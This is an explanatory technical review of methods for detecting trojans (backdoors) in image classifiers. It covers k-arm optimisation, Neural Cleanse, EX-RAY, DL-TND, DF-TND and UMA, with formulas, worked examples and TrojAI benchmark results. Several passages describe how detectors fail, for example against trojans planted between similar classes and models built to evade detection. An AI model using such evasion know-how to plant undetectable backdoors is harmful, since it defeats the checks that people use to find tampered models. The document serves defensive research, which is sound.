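Similar classes can produce small triggers in a clean model. In one clean model from TrojAI's fourth round, classes 4 and 20 were similar traffic signs. The scanner found a small pattern that changed the model's prediction from class 4 to class 20 and resembled the symbol in the middle of the class-20 sign. Pre-screening is unlikely to remove such pairs, since a classifier tends to give a high logit to a class that looks like the correct one.

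Shen and colleagues solve this by searching in both directions. If two classes differ only in a small symbol, a small pattern should be enough to turn either into the other, whereas a planted trojan usually works in one direction only. Another fourth-round model had a trojan that sent class 13 to class 1. A small trigger changed every class-13 image, although the two signs looked different. Changing class 1 to class 13 was much harder.

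For each pair, the scanner divides the score in the suspected direction by the score in the opposite direction:

A(victim, target) = score for victim → target / score for target → victim

It then favours pairs with a high ratio. In the following invented example, two pairs have triggers of the same size in the suspected direction but different ratios. The scanner has spent 40 units of time on each search.

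| Pair | Victim → target | Score | Target → victim | Score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trojan | 2,000 to 400 | 290 | 5,000 to 4,000 | 50 | 5.8 |
| Similar classes | 900 to 400 | 263 | 1,000 to 450 | 236 | 1.1 |

The ratio is another reason to correct the sign in the score. With the printed sign, the opposite direction for the planted trojan would score −25 + 25 = 0, so computing the ratio would mean dividing by zero.

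The paper uses the ratio only for label-specific arms and does not explain how the scanner compares a ratio of 5.8 with a universal arm's score of 183. It also describes the ratio as a way to choose pairs, while the final verdict depends on trigger size. If a clean pair already has a trigger below 300 after the warm-up, avoiding that pair later would not prevent a false alarm. PurduePAML's README lists a "ratio" detection bound alongside those for universal and label-specific trojans, which suggests that the released program also uses the ratio in the verdict.

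Shen and colleagues did not apply the symmetry test to universal trojans because they rarely saw this confusion when searching for them. But it did occur when Neural Cleanse searched a clean model for a universal trojan and found the antler-like pattern for "deer".

The test fails when an attacker plants a trojan between two similar classes. In one model from TrojAI's second round, the victim and target signs differed only in the symbol at the centre. The triggers shrank at the same pace in both directions, so the ratio stayed close to 1 and the scanner rarely chose the pair. It spent most of its optimisation rounds on a different pair. The trigger for that pair never became small enough to indicate a trojan, so the scanner reported the model as clean.

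EX-RAY compares the features that make up a trigger instead of relying on its size. It starts with a trigger that another scanner has found for a pair of classes. It then searches one of the network's later layers for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Swapping those neurons' outputs between a victim image and a target image must make the network swap their labels. EX-RAY next finds the set that separates victim images with the trigger from the same images without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that already distinguish the classes, and EX-RAY treats it as natural.

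Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a clean model in which two classes were blue octagons with different symbols in the middle. ABS found a trigger that looked like the target's symbol. The two sets of neurons had much in common in this model, but little in a trojaned model from the same round.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a label either by adding features of the target class or by suppressing features of the victim class. When Liu and colleagues required the swap to work only from victim to target, the two sets for one natural trigger shared only one entry, so the trigger would have looked planted.

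Across tests, EX-RAY removed 78–100% of ABS's false alarms but also missed up to 30% of the trojans ABS detected. EX-RAY does not need trigger sizes to differ between the two directions, so it could in principle recognise a planted trigger between similar classes, provided the trigger uses features other than the ones that distinguish those classes.

### How long the search should take

Shen and colleagues also calculated how long the scanner should take, on average, to finish the target label's trigger. Let t be the time for one round, R the number of rounds the target label needs, and p the probability that it has the highest score when the scanner chooses an arm. Random choices also reach the target label, so the probability that the scanner works on it in any selective round is

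q = (1 − ε)p + ε / K

The warm-up takes 2K rounds, two of which go to the target label. It needs another R − 2 rounds, and the scanner takes 1/q rounds on average to provide each one. The expected time is therefore

2Kt + (R − 2)t / q

Neural Cleanse finishes one label before starting the next. The target label is equally likely to be at any position in the order, so on average the scanner searches (K + 1)/2 labels, which takes (K + 1)Rt / 2.

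The next table applies both formulas with R = 50, the paper's figure for TrojAI's first round, and p = 0.5, chosen only for illustration. Times are in rounds.

| Arms | K-arm warm-up | K-arm selective rounds | K-arm total | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 117 | 127 | 150 |
| 20 | 40 | 132 | 172 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 137 | 2,137 | 25,025 |

K-arm optimisation saves little time with five arms and a lot with 1,000, but with 1,000 arms the warm-up still takes up nearly all of the search time. Pre-screening is therefore valuable for ImageNet models, where reducing 1,000 arms to 20 cuts the expected total from 2,137 rounds to 172.

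To prove that their method is faster than Neural Cleanse, Shen and colleagues assume that q is above 2/K and that R is usually larger than 2K. The second assumption is reasonable for the first TrojAI round, where R is 50 and 2K is 10. It fails for large models, including an ImageNet model with 1,000 arms, unless R is above 2,000. Even with 1,000 arms and R = 50, however, k-arm optimisation is still faster on average as long as the scanner chooses the target label in slightly more than 0.2% of selective rounds.

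The comparison with pre-selection is closer. If pre-selection keeps m labels after the warm-up and the target is one of them, its expected time is 2Kt + (m + 1)(R − 2)t / 2. Keeping three labels out of five gives 106 rounds, fewer than the 127 for k-arm optimisation in the table. Keeping 100 out of 1,000 gives 4,424 rounds, about twice as many as k-arm optimisation takes. These figures exclude cases where pre-selection discards the target label and so misses the trojan. For models with few labels, avoiding that mistake is a stronger reason to use k-arm optimisation than speed.

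The most doubtful assumption is that p stays the same throughout the scan. If a clean label like arm C had the highest score for the whole scan, p would be 0. With five arms, q would then be 0.06 and the expected time would be 810 rounds, more than five times as long as for Neural Cleanse. In a real scan, p should rise as random choices help shrink the target label's trigger, but the formula leaves this out.

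The formula also treats every round as equally long. A failed round runs for the full 10 epochs, while a successful one can end sooner, and a universal arm processes more images than a label-specific one.

The calculation applies only to trojaned models. A clean model has no target label, so the scan runs until its time limit unless a natural feature produces a small enough trigger.

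## How well does k-arm optimisation detect trojans?

In its developers' main tests, k-arm optimisation classified about 90% of models correctly and took a few minutes per model. The trojans in those tests had patch triggers, which suit the method. When other researchers tried it on 500 trojaned models built to resemble clean ones, it detected none of them.

### Comparison with other scanners

Shen and colleagues compared k-arm optimisation with other scanners on 3,231 models from the training sets of TrojAI's first four rounds. The rounds became harder in several ways.

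| Round | Classes per model | Clean images per class | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | Universal trojans with polygon triggers |
| 2 | 5–25 | 20 | Label-specific trojans and filter triggers |
| 3 | 5–25 | 10–20 | Adversarial training |
| 4 | 15–44 | 2–5 | Triggers that work only under certain conditions, such as in one part of the image |

Natural trojans are less common in models that have had adversarial training, which means training a model partly on images with small changes designed to fool it.

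The researchers left out models with filter triggers because some of the other scanners do not support them. This removed 889 trojaned models and no clean ones. Rounds two to four then had 1,560 clean and 671 trojaned models left, so a scanner that labelled every model clean would have been 70% accurate. AUC is a better measure than accuracy here because it does not depend on the share of clean models.

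In the next table, each round's column gives accuracy and then AUC. TABOR is a scanner that adds further penalties to Neural Cleanse's search. The k-arm figures are for the most accurate version in each round.

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Seconds per model, round 1 | Seconds per model, rounds 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 0.73 | – | – | – | 624 | Over 30,000 |
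| Pre-selection | 71%, 0.72 | 51%, 0.54 | 58%, 0.61 | 55%, 0.55 | 508 | 3,210–3,708 |
| ABS | 67%, 0.70 | 62%, 0.57 | 71%, 0.56 | 79%, 0.55 | 543 | 525–1,527 |
| TABOR | 80%, 0.81 | 55%, 0.59 | 60%, 0.57 | 60%, 0.55 | 1,142 | Over 30,000 |
| Wang and colleagues' data-limited detector | 85%, 0.86 | 60%, 0.62 | 65%, 0.61 | 65%, 0.64 | 1,110 | Over 26,000 |
| K-arm optimisation | 90%, 0.90 | 89%, 0.89 | 91%, 0.91 | 89%, 0.89 | 276 | 204–341 |

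Wang and colleagues' detector came close to k-arm optimisation in round one, but from round two onwards no scanner except k-arm optimisation had an AUC above 0.64. In round four, ABS had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 79%, probably because a large share of the models were clean. Shen and colleagues quote an average accuracy of 57% for Neural Cleanse in rounds two to four, but don't give figures for the individual rounds.

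False alarms were the main problem for the other scanners. Neural Cleanse completes its search for every clean label, so each one has a good chance of producing a small natural pattern that can be mistaken for a trigger. Shen and colleagues report the same problem for TABOR and for the detector by Wang and colleagues.

Allowing larger triggers makes false alarms more common. In EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues raised the maximum trigger size that ABS could report from 400 to 3,200 pixels. At 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models in round two. K-arm optimisation's size threshold of 300 guards against this, but it risks missing large triggers.

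Round four is the best test of k-arm optimisation with little data. The method was as accurate there as in round two, even though it had two to five images per class instead of 20. But the round-four models had also gone through adversarial training, which should have made false alarms rarer, so this doesn't prove that the number of images is unimportant.

The comparison may slightly favour k-arm optimisation, because Shen and colleagues tuned its settings on 40 models from round two. They ran Wang and colleagues' detector and TABOR using the original developers' code, and mention no similar tuning. But those 40 models are a small part of the total, and k-arm optimisation did equally well in the other rounds.

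### What each part of the method adds

Shen and colleagues also tested the scheduler alone, then added pre-screening and finally the symmetry test, which compares the searches in both directions between two classes. The accuracies and times below are averages for rounds two to four.

| Version | Accuracy | AUC in rounds 2, 3 and 4 | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler alone | 79% | 0.77, 0.80, 0.81 | 1,773 |
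| With pre-screening | 78% | 0.76, 0.80, 0.79 | 138 |
| With pre-screening and symmetry | 89% | 0.89, 0.91, 0.89 | 278 |

The scheduler accounts for a little over half of the improvement in AUC. On its own, its AUC was 0.15 to 0.19 higher than that of the best other scanner in each round. Pre-screening made the scan about 13 times faster and had little effect on accuracy. The symmetry test doubled the scanning time but added another 0.10 to 0.13 to the AUC.

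The other scanners in the comparison all lacked a test for natural features and might have done much better with one. Reese and colleagues report that EX-RAY, which provides such a test, improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and ABS's by 17–41%.

Shen and colleagues' main claims for speed and accuracy come from different versions of k-arm optimisation. They describe the method as 10.8, 8.6 and 4.8 times faster than the fastest other scanner in rounds two, three and four, but those figures are for the version without the symmetry test, which was about 78% accurate. The version with 89% accuracy was 4.5, 4.9 and 2.6 times faster.

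The 89% accuracy also doesn't measure how often the scanner finds the real trojan. In the roughly 10% of trojaned models where the target label's trigger never became the smallest, the scanner could still have reported a trojan because of a small trigger for a different label. This would count as a correct detection even though the scanner had identified the wrong target label.

The paper does not give separate true and false positive rates for the TrojAI models. If k-arm optimisation made mistakes equally often on clean and trojaned models, its false positive rate would be about 11%. On a site with ten trojaned models among 10,000, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms.

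### Results on hidden models

The TrojAI leaderboard was a more independent test because competitors did not know which of the hidden models were trojaned. It also included filter triggers. Its rankings are from early 2021 and depend on cross-entropy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden models | 100 | 144 | 288 | 288 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
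| Rank | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Seconds per model | 290 | 290 | 232 | 201 |

K-arm optimisation's AUCs on the hidden models are close to those on the training sets, so the earlier results did not come from tuning on those sets. On the same hidden models, ABS had AUCs of 0.70, 0.53, 0.56 and 0.48, and Neural Cleanse exceeded the time limit in every round.

Shen and colleagues say in their introduction that k-arm optimisation reached the target in all four rounds, but in their results section they report that it did so in only three. In round two, its cross-entropy was just above the target, although its AUC was the highest on the leaderboard.

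The good results with filter triggers are surprising, because the published method does not cover them. Either the search found small patches that set off the filter trojans, or the submitted program included something extra. The leaderboard scores are therefore weaker evidence about the published algorithm than the training-set comparison is.

Other trigger-inversion teams had mixed results. Reese and colleagues list each team's best scores over the whole programme. The Purdue team, which developed k-arm optimisation, had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92 in the four rounds. A team led by the research institute SRI scored 0.88 to 0.93 in rounds two to four, and one from Indiana University scored 0.61 to 0.71. Because these are each team's best scores, some of Purdue's may come from detectors other than k-arm optimisation.

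According to Reese and colleagues' final report, k-arm optimisation cuts scanning time by 62–99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse, and "can also slightly improve accuracy". The 2021 paper claimed much larger accuracy gains, of 20 percentage points over ABS and 31 over Neural Cleanse.

### Moving a detector to new models

The programme's testers ran detectors submitted in rounds two, three and four on models from the other rounds to see whether the detectors had become too specialised. The Purdue and Rutgers team's round-two detectors worked well on round two, less well on round three and poorly on round four. Some of its round-three detectors also did well on round two, but none generalised to round four. The round-four detectors generalised best, with some doing well on round two and reasonably well on round three.

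All these models were image classifiers for similar artificial traffic signs, so performance could drop more on a different kind of image. The poor results on later rounds show that a detector needs adjusting even when it has no classifier to train, as with k-arm optimisation.

The testers checked for overfitting, where a detector does well only on the models used to develop it. Three early round-four submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team scored very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next submission scored worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and the team met the target. The testers found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the hidden test models, since scores on the separate holdout set were similar.

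They also looked at which kinds of model detectors got wrong, using ten Purdue and Rutgers submissions for round four with an average AUC of 0.90. The network's architecture changed detection accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Trojans with one trigger were harder to detect than those with two, by about eight points. The detectors also did worse on models with fewer classes, which is unexpected because the search has fewer labels to consider in those models.

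The share of training images that carried the trigger also made a difference of about eight points, but Reese and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction. They say in their discussion of the results that a larger share makes detection harder, but in their conclusion they list a smaller share as the difficult case.

None of this tests k-arm optimisation's own settings, such as ε or the size threshold. The programme did study how detectors respond to changes in their settings, but it used detectors for object recognition and PDF malware. The learning rate used in retraining strongly affected the verdicts of the two object-recognition detectors. The main evidence on k-arm optimisation's settings is still the developers' tuning on small sets of round-two models.

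### Small tests on other attacks

Shen and colleagues also tested k-arm optimisation on two sets of ImageNet models. The first contained six models with label-specific trojans, planted through hidden-trigger poisoning, and seven clean models. The second contained seven models with universal patch trojans and seven clean ones.

| Scanner | Label-specific: accuracy | Label-specific: time per model | Universal: accuracy | Universal: time per model |
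|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Did not finish | About two weeks (estimate) | 71% | 61 hours |
| Pre-selection | 54% | 48 hours | 64% | 12 hours |
| ABS | 100% | 4.5 days | 100% | 82 minutes |
| K-arm optimisation, best version | 100% | 67 minutes | 100% | 4 minutes |

K-arm optimisation was no more accurate than ABS here, but it was about 97 times faster on the first set and 22 times faster on the second. Accuracy again fell without the symmetry test, to 85% (11 of 13 models) on the label-specific set.

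The perfect scores are weak evidence because the sets are small. A scanner that wrongly flags 35% of clean models would clear all seven about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Likewise, one that catches only 61% of trojaned models has about a 5% chance of catching all six. The speed difference is more convincing because it is large and the number of searches clearly explains it.

A third test used input-specific triggers. Shen and colleagues planted them in four CIFAR-10 models and four models trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They also tested four clean models for each dataset. Trigger size was little help in detecting the trojans, because no single small pattern could replace all the different triggers. But pre-screening identified the target label in all eight trojaned models and flagged none of the clean ones. They had raised the share of images required for pre-screening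 from 65% to 70% for this test.

The part of the method that succeeded was a check on clean images, which involves no trigger search. This check would be hard to use to decide whether models in general contain trojans. In an ImageNet model, the usual 65% limit can leave 20 candidate labels, nearly all of them clean. The check found all eight trojans, but one that catches only 69% of such trojans would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

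### Models built to evade detection

Zhao, Li and Chen (2024) ran a much larger test in *UMA*, using 1,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition whose organisers deliberately made the trojans hard to find. The organisers planted each trojan in a clean model while keeping the weights and internal features close to the original's. Half of the models had universal trojans, with either patch or blended triggers, and half were clean. The models were split equally among four standard image datasets.

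| Scanner | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 63% | 28% | 0.72 |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 3% | 3% | 0.52 |
| K-arm optimisation | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| UMA | 88% | 14% | 0.91 |

K-arm optimisation classified every model as clean. Neural Cleanse also uses trigger inversion and found 63% of the trojans, so trigger inversion in general can't be at fault. The cause is more likely to be something that k-arm optimisation adds, or the settings that Zhao and colleagues used, which they do not list.

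Pre-screening is one possible reason the AUC was exactly 0.50 on all four datasets. It relies on poisoning to raise the target label's logit on clean images, and a trojaned model that behaves almost exactly like a clean one may not show that effect. If pre-screening discarded every label, the scanner would have no triggers to compare and would give all models the same score. A badly chosen size threshold could also make the scanner classify every model as clean, but trigger sizes would normally still differ, so the AUC would differ at least slightly from 0.50.

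Zhao and colleagues' method, UMA, tries to remove natural features before searching for a trigger. For each class, it retrains the model's later layers until the model no longer recognises clean images of that class, while changing its responses to other classes as little as possible. A trojan for that class should survive, because its trigger does not depend on what the class normally looks like. UMA then searches the altered model for a small trigger.

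As a final check, UMA trains a rough clean model from scratch and tries the trigger on it. If the trigger works on 30% or more of the images, UMA treats it as a natural feature that both models have learned. In a separate test with five other attacks, this check reduced the average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 models from 24% to 6.4%.

Those five attacks used large patches, composite triggers, reflections, filters and changes to an image's frequencies. UMA's average AUC was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 models and 0.97 on traffic-sign models. Zhao and colleagues tested only UMA on these 700 models, so k-arm optimisation's zero detections apply only to the competition models. UMA also needs more clean data than k-arm optimisation. It uses the test set or part of the training set, which is enough to train a rough new model, while k-arm optimisation worked in TrojAI with as few as two images per class.

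Trojans without a trigger pattern are also a problem for k-arm optimisation. Berta, Danner and colleagues studied attacks that add natural images unrelated to the model's task and label them all as one of its classes (*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, 2026). They used k-arm optimisation and Wang and colleagues' detectors as baselines, and report that detectors built for trigger patterns do not work well on these trojans. K-arm optimisation searches for a small pattern that changes the label of ordinary images, and these attacks need not create one.

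## How do the detectors of Wang et al. work with a few images or none?

Neural Cleanse and k-arm optimisation both judge a model by the size of the smallest trigger they can find. Wang and colleagues built two detectors that examine the network's internal responses instead. The data-limited detector, DL-TND, runs two kinds of search on a few clean images and checks whether both activate the same neurons. The data-free detector, DF-TND, can start from random noise. It searches for an input that makes neurons respond strongly, then checks whether one label's logit has risen abnormally. ("TND" stands for "TrojanNet detector".)

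### A shortcut open to every image

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a universal trojan creates a shortcut in the network through which any input can reach the target label.

The detectors use a link between trojans and adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to make a network misclassify a picture. A perturbation can be per-image, calculated for one picture, or universal, calculated to work on many. In a clean network, the two kinds usually have little in common. Changing a few pixels may make the network label one cat a "plane" but have no effect on a ship, and a pattern that works on every picture normally has to be much larger. In a trojaned network, searching for either kind can produce the same pattern, because the trojan's shortcut works on every picture.

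Other researchers have found signs of such a shortcut. Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, calculated a perturbation for each image in a set, added it to every image in the set, and counted how often the label changed. They compared only ten networks, all small and trained on pictures of clothing. The label changed 8% of the time in clean networks and between 30% and 81% of the time in trojaned ones. Two of their four triggers had no fixed pattern. One of these darkened three pixels if they were bright and brightened them if they were dark, and perturbations still transferred easily from one picture to another.

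In *TrojanZoo* (2020), a large comparison of trojan attacks and defences, trojaned models often had a universal perturbation of one pixel, while clean models did not.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, looked for the shortcut by recording which neurons tended to respond together in 70 trojaned and 70 clean networks that classified handwritten digits. In the trojaned networks, the most prominent loop of correlated neurons often included a strong link between an early layer and a late one, which they hardly ever saw in clean networks. They first used images with the trigger, which a scanner would not have, but the two groups of networks still differed when the researchers used slightly altered clean images instead.

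### Two searches for every label

DL-TND tests each label k as a possible target. Like Neural Cleanse, it represents a candidate trigger with a mask M and a pattern P. The stamped image is again x′.

The first search looks for one mask and pattern to use on all the images. The pattern must change the label of every image outside class k but leave the images in class k alone. The scanner minimises

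Σ ℓ_change(x′) over images outside k + Σ ℓ_keep(x′) over images in k + λ‖M‖₁

where

ℓ_change(x′) = max{ f_y(x′) − max f_j(x′) over j ≠ y, −τ }

ℓ_keep(x′) = max{ max f_j(x′) over j ≠ k − f_k(x′), −τ }

Here f_j is the logit for label j, and y is the label the network gave the clean image. The last term keeps the mask small.

Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat a logit of 9 for "cat" and 4 for the runner-up, "dog". Then ℓ_change is 9 − 4 = 5. If the pattern lowers "cat" to 3 and raises "plane" to 8, the difference is 3 − 8 = −5. With τ = 2, the loss cannot go below −2, so changing that picture's logits further cannot reduce it, and the search can focus on pictures whose labels have not changed.

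This search does not require images to be classified as label k, but the attacker's trigger meets its requirements only when k is the true target. If the target is "plane", the trigger changes the predicted label of every image except those of planes, as the search for "plane" requires. The same trigger fails the search for "ship" because it leaves plane images' labels unchanged and changes the labels of ship images to "plane".

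The second search gives each image outside class k its own mask and pattern, and this time the stamped image must receive label k. The scanner minimises

ℓ_keep(x′) + λ‖M‖₁

for each image separately. The loss ℓ_keep is low whenever label k has the highest logit, so it also works for moving an image into class k.

A ten-class model with five images per class requires ten universal searches and 10 × 45 = 450 per-image searches. With 43 classes and two images per class, the number of per-image searches rises to 43 × 84 = 3,612. With 1,000 classes and one image per class, it would be 999,000. Each per-image search uses only one image, and a scanner can run many at once, but the number still grows with the square of the number of classes. This may be one reason DL-TND took more than seven hours per model in Shen and colleagues' tests on TrojAI's later rounds.

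### Comparing the network's responses

Each image outside class k now has two altered versions, one with the shared pattern and one with its own. DL-TND runs both through the network and records the outputs of the penultimate layer, the last layer of features before the network computes its logits. This gives two lists of numbers, a and b, with one number per neuron. Their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

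where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Here is an invented example with three neurons.

| Label tested | Response with shared pattern | Response with own pattern | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target label | 9, 1, 2 | 8, 2, 1 | 76 / 77.0 = 0.99 |
| Clean label | 2, 7, 1 | 6, 1, 3 | 22 / 49.8 = 0.44 |

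For the target label, the first neuron dominates the responses to both patterns, which suggests that they use the same route. For the clean label, the two patterns activate different neurons.

The scanner repeats this for every image outside class k and takes a percentile of the scores, called the detection index. If the index is at least T₁, it reports a trojan with target label k. The next table uses five invented images per label and T₁ = 0.7.

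| Label tested | Similarity scores, sorted | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target label | 0.60, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Trojan |
| Clean label | 0.05, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | Clean |

Using a percentile keeps one unusual image from determining the result. The target label exceeds the threshold despite one image scoring only 0.60, and the clean label stays below it despite one image scoring 0.82. Wang and colleagues plotted the scores for a real trojaned network, where the target label's scores clustered near 1 and the other labels' scores were spread around 0.

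Wang and colleagues also tried a version that does not need T₁ and instead compares the labels' detection indices using Neural Cleanse's outlier test. The published formula uses the absolute distance from the median, so it would also flag a label with unusually low similarity, although the shortcut hypothesis gives no reason to suspect such a label.

### What the rule can miss

DL-TND's verdict does not depend on the size of the trigger. Neural Cleanse can miss a trojan if the smallest working trigger is large, but DL-TND can still detect it if both searches find the same shortcut. Similarity scores are also easier to compare across models because cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, while a trigger's size in pixels depends on the size of the picture.

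Size still affects the searches, because both penalise large masks. Suppose a trigger covers 200 pixels, but changing five unrelated pixels is enough to make the network classify one image of a cat as a plane. The per-image search will probably find those five pixels, while the universal search may still find something like the trigger. The two responses may then differ, and the scanner may miss the trojan. For large triggers such as watermarks, Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the searches with several values of λ and checking each set of results.

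Label-specific trojans are a more basic problem. In a ten-class model with one victim class, the shortcut works for only one of the nine non-target classes, or about 11% of their images if the classes are the same size. The universal search must also change the predictions for the other eight classes, which the trigger alone can't do. Even if the victim images had high similarity scores, the 75th percentile would not reflect them, because it doesn't depend on how high the top quarter of the scores are. A scanner could search each pair of victim and target classes separately, but that would bring back the computation that label-specific scanning requires.

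### A threshold from theory

Choosing T₁ normally requires reference models, but *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) introduced a related test with a fixed threshold of ½. The test calculates a small perturbation that changes the label of one image and checks whether it also changes the label of another image from the same class. The average probability that it does is called the expected transferability (ET).

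For any pair of images, either both perturbations transfer, only one does, or neither does. Call the probabilities of these outcomes p_both, p_one and p_neither. The two images are drawn in the same way, so a one-way transfer is equally likely in either direction. Therefore

ET = p_both + ½ p_one

The three probabilities add up to 1, so replacing p_one with 1 − p_both − p_neither gives

ET = ½ + ½ (p_both − p_neither)

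ET is above ½ exactly when more pairs transfer in both directions than in neither. If 10% of pairs transfer both ways, 20% one way and 70% not at all, ET is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.7) = 0.2. If the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, ET is 0.875.

The algebra holds for every network, but the claim that clean networks fall below ½ is supported mainly by experiments. These show that a perturbation normally has to be much larger to work on a group of images than on one. For trojaned networks, Xiang and colleagues assume that the trigger is close to the smallest perturbation that works on each image. A large trigger can make this assumption false, just as it can make DL-TND's two searches disagree.

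A search can end at a different perturbation each time, so Xiang and colleagues repeat it from new random starting points until the perturbations it finds stop affecting additional images. Their test judges each class separately, so it works on two-class models, such as a classifier that reports whether a patient has a disease, where an outlier test has too few labels to compare. It needs at least two images from a class because it tries one image's perturbation on another.

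### Searching from noise

DF-TND needs no real images because it can start from random noise, which it adjusts to make neurons respond as strongly as possible. Earlier studies had found that some neurons in trojaned networks respond unusually strongly to the trigger, so this search may reconstruct something like the trigger.

From each starting image x, called a seed, the search looks for a mask M, a pattern P and weights w that maximise

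w₁r₁(x′) + w₂r₂(x′) + … + w_d r_d(x′) − λ‖M‖₁

Here rᵢ is the response of neuron i in the penultimate layer, which has d neurons. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

DF-TND adjusts the weights during the search so that neurons with stronger responses count for more, and the user does not have to guess which neurons matter. If all the weights stayed at 1/d, the search would maximise the average response, and a few trojan-related neurons might make little difference among hundreds of others.

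ABS also looks for neurons tied to a target label, but it sets each neuron's output directly and measures the effect on the logits. DF-TND changes only the input, so an input can produce every response it finds. DF-TND could still fail if an ordinary feature makes some neuron respond more strongly than the trigger does.

DF-TND next measures how much each label's logit rose, averaged over N seeds:

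L_k = (1/N) Σ [ f_k(x′) − f_k(x) ]

If L_k is at least a threshold T₂, the scanner reports a trojan with target label k. The search formula contains no label, so one search from each seed covers every possible target, whereas DL-TND needs separate searches for each label.

Wang and colleagues plotted the logits for ten inputs in a trojaned network and a clean one. The target label's logit rose by at least 600 for every input in the trojaned network, while no logit in the clean network rose by more than 10. For both noise inputs and clean images, they recommend setting the threshold T₂ between 55 and 400, and report detection rates in that range of more than 85% for trojaned models and more than 90% for clean ones. Some models must have been harder to tell apart than the plotted pair, since any threshold between 10 and 600 would separate those two.

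The search also produces a picture that a person can inspect. In trojaned networks, the changes to the seed often had the shape of the trigger, while in clean networks they looked like noise. The colour and position could be wrong, possibly because convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole picture and so respond to a shape wherever it appears. When the researchers enlarged the trigger from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 pixels, the reconstructed pattern also grew.

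An optional second stage finds the neuron with the largest response or weight and maximises that neuron alone. For ten noise inputs, this raised the largest increase in the target label's logit from 600 to 2,500 and lowered the other labels' logits further.

### How the search takes a step

Both detectors use proximal gradient descent to update the mask, then the pattern, and then, in DF-TND, the weights, and they repeat this cycle. Each update first moves the values in the direction that improves the main part of the objective, then applies the size penalty and any limits on the values. Wang and colleagues ran DF-TND for 5,000 iterations.

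The mask shows why the second part is useful. A trigger should leave most pixels untouched, so most mask values should be exactly 0. Ordinary gradient descent tends to overshoot 0 and hover around it, because the penalty pulls with the same force however small the value is. The proximal method instead takes the value a that results from the gradient step and finds the m that minimises

λ|m| + (m − a)² / 2η

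where η is the step size. The first term favours a small m, and the second favours staying close to a. For positive m, the slope is λ + (m − a)/η, which is 0 when m = a − ηλ. If a is positive but smaller than ηλ, the best choice is m = 0. The same reasoning applies to negative values, so the update moves every value towards 0 by ηλ and sets it to 0 if it would cross over. This is called soft-thresholding. The algorithm then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

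The next table shows four mask values when ηλ = 0.05.

| After the gradient step | After soft-thresholding | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1.20 | 1.15 | 1 |
| −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |

In principle, each mask value should be 0 or 1, because the trigger either covers a pixel or does not. The algorithm allows values in between so that it can change the mask gradually. The pattern has no size penalty, so its update is just a gradient step followed by clipping to the valid brightness range, 0 to 255.

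The weights must stay non-negative and add up to 1. After the gradient step, the algorithm subtracts the same number c from every weight and replaces negative results with 0:

wᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − c)

It chooses c so that the new weights add up to 1. This gives the closest valid set of weights, an operation called projection.

Suppose four neurons have responses of 1, 2, 1 and 6, and each starts with a weight of 0.25. The slope of the objective with respect to each weight is that neuron's response, so a step of size 0.05 adds 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30 to the weights. The weights become 0.30, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.55, which add up to 1.5. Subtracting c = 0.125 from each brings the total back to 1. If the responses stayed the same, the weights would change as follows.

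| Step | Neuron 1 (response 1) | Neuron 2 (response 2) | Neuron 3 (response 1) | Neuron 4 (response 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weight soon concentrates on the neuron with the strongest response. In a real search, the input changes too, so another neuron can become the one with the strongest response before the weights settle.

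The paper appears to have a sign error in this update. It poses the general problem as a minimisation, which requires a step against the slope, but it prints a minus sign for the mask and the pattern and a plus sign for the weights. As printed, the plus sign would move weight away from the strongest neurons, contrary to the stated aim of maximising the weighted response. The example above follows that aim.

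### Results with a few images per class

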